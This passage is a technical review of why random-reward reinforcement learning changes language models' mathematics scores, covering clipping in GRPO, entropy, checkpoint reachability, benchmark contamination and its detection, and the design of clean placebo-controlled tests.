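$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\eta g)-f(\theta)] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\;\mathrm{Cov}(g)\big)$$

Random rewards can raise the average score across runs if an update in one direction raises the score more than the opposite update lowers it. This is likely when the starting score is low, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but could gain up to 86.5. If half of the runs lose 10 points and the other half gain 40, the average gain is 15 points, even though the updates were not biased towards better answers. An average gain under random rewards therefore does not prove that the updates are biased.

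The proof applies only to the raw gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser, adds momentum and rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so the weight updates may not average exactly zero.

### Clipping as a hidden push

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the clipping rule, which can break the cancellation once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the rollouts. Clipping stops the upward push on a token once ρ, its current probability divided by its old one, reaches 1 + ε, and the downward push once ρ reaches 1 − ε. A fair coin makes upward and downward pushes equally likely. Writing a for the average size of an advantage, the average push on ρ is

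$$\text{push} = \begin{cases} +a/2 & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon < \rho < 1+\varepsilon\\ -a/2 & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

This assumes that the token's own coin toss hasn't already influenced ρ, which is true if the optimiser uses each group of rollouts only once. Inside the interval, the two pushes cancel, as before. If ρ is outside it, clipping removes the push that would move ρ further away, and the remaining push moves it back towards the interval.

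Whether a token can leave the interval depends on its old probability. With ε = 0.2:

| Old probability | Lower bound | Upper bound | Possible average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.08, which no probability can reach | Up only |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | Up or down |

A token at 0.90, like any token above 1/1.2 (about 0.83), can never become probable enough for clipping to push it down, so any average push it gets is upwards. Clipping starts to push the rare token down after it gains less than half a percentage point. Over many updates, the policy should drift towards whatever it was already most likely to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes solving problems with code, which works well for this model. The same drift would do little for a model whose usual methods are less useful, which could explain the differences between model families.

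The single-token calculation probably overstates the drift, because probabilities at one position must sum to one. Suppose the token at 0.90 has just one alternative, at 0.10. If the likely token rises to 0.95, the alternative falls to 0.05, below its lower bound of 0.08, and clipping pushes it back up. If the likely token falls to 0.85, the alternative rises to 0.15, above its upper bound of 0.12, and clipping pushes it back down. So clipping mostly pulls both tokens towards their old probabilities. The likely token gets a further upward push only if it falls below its own lower bound of 0.72.

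If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear on average without it. Shao and colleagues removed or avoided clipping in several ways. Scores then varied more, rising in some runs and falling in others, with little or no improvement on average. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because clipping also limits how far each batch can move the policy. Removing it therefore changes the noise as well as the bias, and a real average gain is harder to detect when runs vary more.

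### Algorithms without clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the same idea in 2025 by changing the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with random rewards and with ground-truth rewards, using four algorithms. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, are close to the textbook policy gradient. RLOO subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not clip. REBEL takes pairs of responses and fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference between their rewards. The other two, PPO and GRPO, both clip.

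RLOO and REBEL improved performance with ground-truth rewards but left it flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another.

Oertell and colleagues also tested the algorithms without a language model, on a two-armed bandit, where a policy repeatedly chooses between two options with the same average reward. With REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the policy did not drift towards either option. With GRPO, it drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, as expected from the clipping argument. This is good evidence that GRPO can have such a bias, because a bandit has no pre-training, answer format or memorised test questions that could explain the result.

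The evidence from the language model is weaker. One seed went up and one went down, which is what an unbiased random walk would produce, so the result doesn't show that GRPO improves the model on average. The flat RLOO curves are also weak evidence. An unbiased gradient guarantees a flat *average* over many runs, but individual runs should still wander, and if they barely moved, the updates were probably small. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is about 0.5 for a fair coin, so its advantages are roughly twice as large as RLOO's. Only some optimisers cancel this difference. A cleaner comparison would run GRPO with and without clipping and change nothing else.

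### How often clipping acts

Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without clipping, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with fair-coin rewards and largely following the settings of the original study. The clipped runs could decline and the unclipped runs often improved, which is the opposite of what the clipping explanation predicts. Shao's team had found little or no average gain without clipping. With so few runs and so much variation between them, chance could produce either pattern.

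In the clipped runs, clipping applied to about 0.1% of tokens on average and never to more than 0.2%. Chen and colleagues split a token's term in the objective into a raw part, ρA, and a correction, the change made by clipping. For their settings and responses of 4,096 tokens, they calculated that the raw part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction, and concluded that the correction is too small for the model to learn anything from it.

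That ratio is a theoretical bound, and it compares the values of the two parts, not their gradients. It also compares a noisy quantity with one that may be steady. The raw pushes point in random directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the sum of steady pushes grows in proportion to that number. If the corrections were each a seventeenth the size of the raw push and all pointed the same way, the two would have moved the model equally far after 17², or 289, updates. Real corrections are presumably smaller and less consistent, so they would take longer to catch up. But a small bias can matter in a run of several hundred steps, so its size alone doesn't rule it out.

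Gains in runs without any clipping are harder for the theory to accommodate. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, without clipping. It rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150 and its score collapsed. (This model writes long solutions and had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so part of the gain could come from shorter answers that no longer hit the limit.)

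*Probe with Participation Trophies* reports an early set of 55 runs in which no token left the clipping interval at any of 27,500 steps. Of the 30 runs with purely random rewards, five gained more than ten points, and the best went from 16.0% to 85.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. The average change over all 30 was only about +3.5 points. A single run can therefore make a large gain without clipping, although clipping may still shift the average score in experiments where it takes effect.

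### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues proposed an alternative in which a model's accuracy determines how well it copes with random rewards. Suppose n_c of a group's G rollouts are correct. Under ground-truth rewards, add up the correct rollouts' rewards after subtracting the group's average. The result is the ideal signal in favour of correct answers:

$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

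Random rewards sometimes miss correct rollouts and sometimes go to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the ideal signal minus the signal that the correct rollouts actually receive, and prove that under a fair coin

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{damage}) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

The expected damage is identical to the ideal signal. On average, then, random rewards destroy the whole signal and leave nothing, which is the zero-gradient argument in another form. For groups of 16:

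| Correct rollouts | Ideal signal | Expected damage | Expected signal left | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

The last column helps explain why Chen and colleagues saw models that start near 50% accuracy oscillate much more than models near 70%. The signal fluctuates most when half of the rollouts are correct and less as accuracy rises from there. The mathematical model is symmetrical around 50%, however, so it predicts that training will be as calm for a language model that gets two of 16 rollouts right as for one that gets 14 right.

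Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't explain why scores should rise. They argue that strong models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve. But the damage is a loss of signal, and random rewards never supplied that signal, so losing less of it doesn't make a model better than it was before training. They also prove that when most rollouts are correct, a larger share of the damage comes from groups in which unrewarded correct answers outnumber rewarded wrong ones, but the average signal is still zero.

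The experiments give the idea some support. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. The three models also differ in size, family and earlier training, so accuracy is only one possible reason.

### Does the model simply become more certain?

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. It is low when the model nearly always picks the same token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. A model that usually knows the right answer but sometimes samples a bad token could score higher just by becoming more certain. Chen and colleagues cite other researchers who trained models directly for low entropy, with no feedback on correctness, and reported substantial gains.

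Random rewards can change entropy even though their average gradient is zero. For a policy that chooses between two options with probabilities β and 1 − β, Chen and colleagues show that the expected change in entropy after one unclipped update is proportional to −Φ, where

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At β = 0.5, Φ is 1 and entropy falls. At β = 0.9, Φ is about −0.76 and entropy rises. Φ changes sign at β = 0.176 and β = 0.824. Random updates therefore tend to make an undecided policy favor one side and a confident policy less certain. Clipping also pushes entropy down. In the runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

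Many of the unclipped runs improved while their entropy rose. They should have got worse if greater certainty caused the gains. Greater certainty also fails to help when the model tends to be wrong. When Chen and colleagues replaced DeepScaleR with harder problems from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated for 20 passes through the data with little improvement. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved steadily on the same problems.

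Clay and colleagues found that the choice of prompts affects entropy and accuracy. They drew rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, and compared a narrow set of 100 mathematics problems with a broad set of 10,000 prompts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the broad set came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. For OLMo 3, it combined mathematics, code and instruction following.

| Model | Prompts | Entropy | Scores |
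|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Narrow | Stays low | Rise on MATH and AMC |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Broad | Jumps at the first step and stays high | Barely change on MATH, fall on AMC |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuned version | Narrow | Falls slightly | GSM8K falls from 86% to about 32%; general knowledge falls from about 65% to 62% and instruction following from about 79% to 77% |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuned version | Broad | Jumps around step 400 | All three collapse |

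The narrow OLMo run is the clearest evidence against entropy as a sufficient cause. The model's entropy fell slightly, and its accuracy in the subject it was training on fell by more than half. Clay and colleagues conclude that narrow training concentrates a model on the responses it was already most likely to give, which helps Qwen and hurts OLMo 3. They also found that entropy took longer to rise in later versions of OLMo 3, which had more fine-tuning.

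Clay and colleagues reason that a model's likely responses receive random rewards more often because the model samples them more often. This explanation is incomplete, because in GRPO those responses also receive random penalties more often, and the two effects cancel. Something else must cause any net change, such as clipping or the curvature of the score. Their narrow set also has a hundredth as many prompts as the broad one, so repetition, to which they attribute part of the effect, may matter as much as subject. The experiment would be more informative with 100 varied prompts in one arm and 10,000 mathematics problems in another.

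In separate experiments, Clay and colleagues found that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model can already do. In the film-quotation task, they used supervised training to raise or lower the quotation's probability before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-1.7B reached 98.7% when supervised training had raised its starting probability to 14%, compared with only 10% otherwise. Models that started at 0% remained at 0%.

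They repeated this with one AIME problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rewarding only the final answer raised the model's success rate from 3.9% to just 10.2%. When supervised training had first raised the rate to 26.6%, the same rewards took it to 85.9%. Rewarding intermediate steps took the original model to 92.2%. These rewards were all genuine, so the experiments don't explain gains from coin-toss rewards. They do show a limit on those gains, because no reward can reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the rollouts, and a coin toss can't lead a model towards it step by step.

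### Two learners, one set of rollouts

A model's rollouts and the way it learns from them normally change together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* separated them by training two OLMo-2-7B checkpoints on the same stored rollouts, with rewards set by the same coin tosses. On average, the later checkpoint gained 3.9 points more than the earlier one when both trained on the earlier checkpoint's rollouts (95% interval −5.1 to 14.8), and 10.7 points more when both trained on the later checkpoint's (3.3 to 19.0). The misalignment model can't explain the difference, because both checkpoints trained on the same reward errors. Clipping can't explain it either, because these runs didn't use it. They also had no reference penalty, entropy bonus or weight decay.

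Of the six tests the researchers had planned, only one was significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that with the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the later checkpoint's score changed more *in either direction*. It is therefore fairly clear that the later checkpoint's score is easier to change, but less clear that it is easier to raise, despite what the averages suggest.

The grading method also affects the result. Some of these models answer a question and then make up another one, and the grader may take its number from the made-up question. When the researchers cut each response off at the first new question, the earlier checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the later one's was 14.5%. Under this rule, random rewards lowered the earlier checkpoint's score to between 21% and 29% on average and raised the later one's to between 38% and 39%. The checkpoints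 still responded differently, but the earlier one, which had seemed to stay flat, had got much worse.

The paper explains the difference by *reachability*, the highest expected score that a given starting model can attain with a fixed budget and a fixed set of permitted training methods. Random-reward training is one such method, so its average gain gives a lower bound on what the model can attain without feedback on correctness. To see how this develops, the researchers trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on synthetic arithmetic, with four ground-truth runs and eight random-reward runs for each. They describe three stages, *dormant*, *receptive* and *autodidactic* (self-taught), which the first three rows of this table illustrate:

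| Checkpoint | Start (%) | Mean gain, ground truth (points) | Mean gain, random (points) | Best random run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training, 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| End of pre-training, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Mid-training, after 5 billion tokens | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 | 77.5 |
| Mid-training, after 50 billion tokens | 20.5 | 78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5 |

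The 26.8-point average gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5, two of them below the starting score. The third stage isn't stable either. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Averaged over all 12, it was about 3.7 points. The paper's charts emphasise the best run at each checkpoint, which makes the transition look much sharper than the averages do.

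A model's starting score is a poor guide to how well it will learn, even from real rewards. Two pre-training checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but training with ground-truth rewards raised one to an average of 5.3% and the other to 31.1%. Among the mid-training checkpoints, the three with the lowest starting scores had three of the four largest mean gains from random rewards. This goes against the idea that stronger models benefit more, and fits with low scores having more room to rise than to fall. But having room to rise isn't enough, since the pre-training checkpoints started even lower and hardly gained from random rewards.

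In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with meaningless strings of random tokens, using the last checkpoint in the table and 32 runs per condition. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run reached 68.5%. When they removed the whole template, including the instruction, every measured score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. But the average was 17.5% with the instruction and 20.4% without it. The average with the instruction was below the starting score because eight runs fell to 5% or less, while only four gained more than ten points.

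Instructions therefore made the model's score change more. The average change, up or down, was 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but the difference in the number of successes, four against none, did not. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the two conditions also used slightly different token filters. Only the strings without an instruction excluded digits and words such as "solve".

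Reachability measures how strongly a checkpoint responds to random rewards, but it doesn't explain what changes inside the model. The paper does not identify the mechanism, and allows that the model may only learn a better way of producing answers it could already find. Its results on answer format give some support to this possibility. In fifteen mid-training runs with random rewards, the model found more correct answers but stopped using the format the prompt asked for. All fifteen runs ended at 50% or more under the usual grader. Under a stricter grader that required the answer line in that format, all of them scored below 50%, and eleven scored zero.

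### Matching the explanations to the results

*Checking the Checkers* lists clipping, model strength and contamination as rival explanations, and points out that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination can supply answers for random updates to bring out, but it can't explain gains on freshly generated arithmetic. The other explanations each leave some of the evidence unexplained:

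| Explanation | Results it fits | Results it does not fit | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping favours likely tokens | GRPO's drift in the bandit; little average gain without clipping in the original study | Unclipped gains on Qwen, Llama and OLMo | GRPO with and without clipping, with updates of matched size and many seeds |
| Accurate models suffer less from misplaced rewards | Smoother training at high accuracy | Any upward drift; different outcomes from identical rollouts | One model on problem sets of varying difficulty |
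| Falling entropy | Gains from training for low entropy alone | Unclipped gains with rising entropy; OLMo 3's loss on GSM8K | Lowering entropy by the same amount without random rewards |
| Narrow prompts strengthen existing habits | Qwen's gains and OLMo 3's losses on mathematics prompts | A gain on average, unless something breaks the cancellation | Narrow and broad sets with equal numbers of prompts |
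| Latent ability of the starting model | Different outcomes from identical rollouts | The large swings between neighbouring mid-training checkpoints | Many seeds per checkpoint, with a grader that ignores invented questions |

A random walk among existing habits may account for more of these results than any single row of the table. Random updates move a model furthest in the directions to which its output is most sensitive. Lin and colleagues found that such directions can control habits like response length or answer boxes, and that a single shift along one of them can raise accuracy considerably. A coin-toss reward is equally likely to push the model either way. If one way leads to a habit that works well and the other leads to a poor score that can't fall much further, some runs will improve greatly, others will fail, and the average may rise. This matches the split among the eight runs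 after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. It also explains why more training can destroy a gain. In one experiment, five runs received ground-truth rewards for 50 steps and coin-toss rewards for the next 450. Two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%.

The idea is still untested as a general account, and it fits Qwen2.5-Math-7B less well. That model started at 49.4% in the original setup, so its score could fall nearly as far as it could rise, and its gains appeared too regularly to look like luck. A consistent bias from clipping may well have contributed to those gains. Adding noise directly to the weights, with the same covariance as the random-reward updates, would show how much of the effect comes from random drift in the weights alone.

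Researchers can use a placebo arm with random rewards without settling why such rewards change scores. The arm does have to match the main experiment in everything that might drive the effect: the clipping range ε, the number of updates per batch of rollouts, the group size, the prompts and their instructions, and the starting checkpoint. Random-reward results from another paper with different settings can't replace it.

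## Ruling out memorised test questions

A model whose pre-training data included a test may have memorised answers that it doesn't reliably produce. Any training that changes its answer format, method or confidence can make it produce those answers more often, so its score may rise whatever the reward was. A placebo arm alone can't distinguish memorised answers from mathematical skill. Researchers also need to test every arm on problems the model may have seen and on problems it can't have seen.

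The issue affects much of the literature. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the Qwen family shows the clearest signs of exposure to the standard mathematics tests.

### Clean training can revive a leaked test

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, leaked test questions on purpose. They gave four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models another 25 billion tokens of pre-training, once with clean data and once with five copies of the test sets from GSM8K and MBPP (short Python tasks) mixed into the first two billion tokens. The exposed models' scores jumped at first, but by the end of pre-training they were about level with the clean models' scores.

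Both versions then went through post-training on clean data, and the exposed models again scored higher on the leaked tests. With one exception, they led by more than 2 points after either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. These leads are small, and the error bars leave out training-seed variance, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the same pattern appeared in both model families, which suggests that a leak can inflate the gain from post-training even when it has no visible effect beforehand.

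After GRPO, the exposed models also did somewhat better on two tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into general skill. HumanEval is better evidence for this than GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions, so remembering the originals might help there too.

### Completing half a question

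*Reasoning or Memorization?* (AAAI 2026) introduced a check for whether a model has already seen the test questions. The researchers cut off each question after 60% of its length and had the model continue it, using greedy decoding and no chat template. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly and how often the model went on to give the right answer.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question (%) | Llama-3.1-8B completes the question (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the right answer (%) |
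|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 |
| AMC, 83 problems | 42.2 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath, 272 problems | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The first three rows are very hard to explain without exposure to the test questions. A model is very unlikely to guess the exact wording of half the questions in a test, and the same model completed none from the two newest tests. The 60% cut-off also matters. When shown 80% of each question, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025, because the last few words of a mathematics question are often predictable.

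The answer column is weaker evidence of stored *answers*. A model that has memorised only the question can complete it and then solve it in the normal way. Some partial questions also give enough away for a good guess: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 15.0% of MATH-500 from the first 60%, compared with 43.6% from the full text. (The base version of Llama is no use for this comparison, because it answered only 1.6% of the full questions in this setup.)

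The test setup can also hide a model's earlier exposure to the test questions. With the chat template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 20.2% of the partial MATH-500 questions. The template also lowered its score on the full questions from 72.2% to 50.6%, which is another sign that the starting score in Shao and colleagues' experiments was too low.

### Arithmetic that no model has seen

The same researchers built RandomCalculation, a generator of new arithmetic problems. It starts with integers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To make an expression with i steps, it picks one expression with j steps and another with i − 1 − j, and joins them with a random +, −, × or ÷. For example, joining two one-step expressions gives a three-step one. A five-step problem contains six starting numbers, so there are more than a trillion possibilities before counting the choice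 of operators. The researchers generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps.

They trained models on 700 problems of five or ten steps and tested them on the other 300. Most answers are long decimals, which the model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct reward gives partial credit. For a response a and a true answer b, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

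where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 200, a response of 200.4 earns about 0.80 and a response of 202 earns about 0.50.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Coin-toss and incorrect-label rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step problems. The researchers attributed the five-step gains to format. Giving high rewards to wrong answers made performance collapse. On MATH-500, however, coin-toss and incorrect-label rewards clearly raised the same model's score. The researchers conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination, not strong mathematical ability.

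The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish the second. Besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in its training prompts, its type of problem and its graded reward, and an untrained model almost never gets full marks on it. Random rewards can't bring out correct answers that the model hardly ever gives, so they would probably fail on these problems even if contamination had nothing to do with their success elsewhere.

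The paper's comparison of responses before and after training has a similar weakness. Responses to MATH-500 stayed closer to the originals after training with random rewards (word overlap of 0.60) than after training with correct rewards (0.56). The researchers interpret this as a sign of memorisation. But the same was true of ten-step RandomCalculation problems (0.25 against 0.19), which the model can't have memorised.

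### Searching for memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using checkpoints trained on spurious rewards. They treated MATH-500 and MinervaMath as contaminated and LiveMathBench as clean. Within each test, they labelled a question "leakage" if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly after, and "stable" if the model answered it correctly both times.

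Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. During training on incorrect labels, Qwen's perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They interpreted the Qwen result as a sign that the model was getting better at retrieving answers but worse at modelling language in general.

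To locate the change, they copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this reproduced. The feed-forward blocks, which are thought to store much of a model's knowledge, mattered more than the attention heads. Layers 18 to 20 of 28 seemed to trigger the retrieval, and layers 21 and 22 seemed to adapt the signal for the rest of the network.

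The researchers then put the untrained weights back into the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on the leakage questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. On LiveMathBench it stayed at 70%. These layers clearly contribute to the gains on the first two tests, but there are three reasons to doubt that the gains consist mainly of memorised answers:

- **The leakage label assumes its conclusion.** A question can go from wrong to right because of memory, format, a better method or luck. The untrained model scored 78% on the MATH-500 leakage questions in the layer experiment, which is odd for questions chosen because it had failed them. Many of the switches may therefore reflect noise or differences in the test setup.
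- **MinervaMath may not be contaminated.** Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of its partial questions, about the same as for LiveMathBench.
- **Most of the new successes survived a targeted test.** Yan and colleagues trained a detector on layer 19 and halved the activity of selected neurons whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of 128 leakage questions from MATH-500, and the model then failed 19 it had previously solved, or 15%. On LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 it never fired. Halving the neurons' activity may leave some retrieval intact, so 15% is not an upper limit on the role of memory.

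The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting or latent ability, so even by their account, some gains may not depend on memorised answers.

### Gains on unfamiliar problems

Models improved with random rewards on freshly generated arithmetic in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, and with placebo rewards on Wu and colleagues' symbol puzzles, so contamination can't be the complete explanation. The models may still have seen similar problems, since a question with new numbers can still be of a familiar type.

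Chen and colleagues' result with a distilled Llama model is less helpful here because it was measured on MATH-500. The original Llama's low completion rate doesn't show what was in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions used to train the distilled version.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has almost certainly seen much of MATH-500, so a gain on that test alone is poor evidence of better reasoning. But stored answers can't be necessary for every placebo gain, and how much they contribute to Qwen's 20-point gain is still unknown. Shao and colleagues' weak placebo results on AIME 2025 are consistent with a large contribution, but those problems are also harder, which could also explain the weak results.

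### Detection after training comes too late

Running a contamination detector on the final model can fail to reveal memorised test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show why in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions in six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model, and held out the other half. They then tested ten detectors before and after GRPO on clean data.

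They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen seen question as more suspicious than an unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. A common detector based on the probability of the model's responses fell from 75% to 61% after GRPO, and another fell from 70% to 52%. The contaminated model's accuracy remained inflated, averaging 45.6% after GRPO, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through both stages with clean data.

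These detectors rely on the model giving higher probabilities on seen questions than on unseen ones. GRPO made the model more confident on unseen questions too, which narrowed the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute this to clipping, because the first detector lost only about 2 points without it. Some runs may have stopped early because the model collapsed, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

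Detection was even harder when the researchers contaminated already-trained reasoning models in a final training step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained almost 12 points on average, yet most detectors performed close to chance. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen.

The partial-prompt test also seems less able to detect exposure after post-training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each, but the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. The post-trained model had presumably seen everything the base model had, so exposure tests are better run on the base model.

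A model can pass a strict test for memorisation and still have seen the questions in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four recent base models keep writing after they had answered a test question, and counted the other test questions they reproduced word for word with their reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% and 9.1%. No model reproduced a complete item from MATH-500 under these conditions, but the benchmark could still have been in their training data.

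### Building the clean tests

A sound design uses several kinds of test, because each covers a weakness of the others.

1. **Check the untrained base model for exposure.** Use partial questions without a chat template, and run the same check on a very recent test to see how often the model completes questions by chance. Treat any test with clear signs of exposure as suspect, and treat old public tests as suspect even if the check finds nothing.
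2. **Collect problems written after the data cutoff.** The cutoff has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning prompts. If the developer hasn't published one, use problems that first appeared after the weights came out. New competitions are small, so combine several, and search for older versions of their problems.
3. **Generate new problems.** Choose a difficulty at which the untrained model sometimes succeeds, and use the same answer format and grader as in the suspect test. Otherwise, the placebo may fail for reasons unrelated to memory.
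4. **Alter known problems.** One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers n above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. With 2³⁶, the answer becomes 8. A model that still answers 7 may well be repeating what it memorised, so count how often each arm gives the *old* answer.
5. **Test every arm on every set.** Use the same final checkpoints from the ground-truth and placebo arms throughout.

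A model may score lower on altered problems because it memorised the originals or because the changes made the problems harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two coding agents lost 13.3 and 15.8 points when researchers modified 89 familiar tasks, and either cause could explain such a drop. Comparing experimental arms on the same altered problems helps separate them, because every arm faces the same change in difficulty.

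### Reading the interaction between reward and test

The question is whether the effect of the reward depends on the test. Write T for the score of the ground-truth arm and P for the score of the placebo arm, with subscripts s for the suspect test and c for the clean one. The interaction is

$$I = (T_s - P_s) - (T_c - P_c)$$

The untrained model's scores cancel out, but they are still needed to see what the placebo did. Take these made-up results:

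| Arm | Suspect test (%) | Clean test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50 | 40 |
| Placebo reward | 70 | 41 |
| Ground-truth reward | 78 | 52 |

The ground-truth arm gained 28 points on the suspect test and 12 on the clean one, but the placebo arm suggests that the reward didn't cause this gap by teaching the model to recall answers. That arm gained 20 points on the suspect test and 1 on the clean one, so most of the extra gain on the suspect test didn't require feedback on correctness. The ground-truth reward beat the placebo by 8 points on the suspect test and 11 on the clean one, so I is −3 and the information in the reward helped about equally on both.

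Other patterns call for different readings:

| Result | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| The placebo gains only on the suspect test | Stored answers, or a habit that suits only that test |
| The placebo gains on both tests | Elicitation, answer format or a starting score that was too low |
| Ground truth beats the placebo on both tests | The reward's information helped beyond any effect of memory |
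| Ground truth beats the placebo only on the suspect test | The reward made recall more reliable, or the clean test was too hard to show progress |

An interaction is noisier than a single gain because it combines four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the interaction has a standard error of √4 × 2 = 4 points. Its 95% interval then extends almost 8 points either way, so the −3 in the example would be indistinguishable from zero. Comparing the arms question by question narrows the interval.

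A clear difference between the tests doesn't prove memorisation, because the suspect test may be easier or more like the training prompts. Using altered versions of the same questions reduces that risk, as does repeating the experiment on a model that can solve some of the suspect test's problems but shows no sign of having been trained on them. If the placebo also raises that model's score more on the suspect test, by a similar margin, the cause is probably the problems themselves.

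## Shuffled and noisy signals in agent training and in imperfect graders

In the mathematics experiments, the reward usually marked a whole answer right or wrong. A language model agent takes many actions before it succeeds or fails, so developers often add a second signal that gives feedback at every step. That signal might help because of its content, its format and vocabulary, or just the extra updates it causes, and each possibility needs its own control. Imperfect graders pose a similar problem, because a placebo can match a grader's error rate without matching which answers it gets wrong.

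### One prediction signal, two routes

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a July 2026 study by the independent researcher Yu Wang, tests whether agents learn better if they also predict what they will see next. It lists 74 preregistered training arms, three of them unfinished. Most use Qwen3 models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Each task allows up to 50 actions and gives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

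At every step, the agent wrote a short prediction of its next location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of containers. A program compared the prediction with the next observation and scored it between 0 and 1. Call the score at step t Φₜ. The study used the predictions in two ways:

- **As a reward.** Each step earned λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1. Over an episode, these differences add up to λ times the last score minus the first, so the total is at most 0.1, which is tiny next to the 10 points for success.
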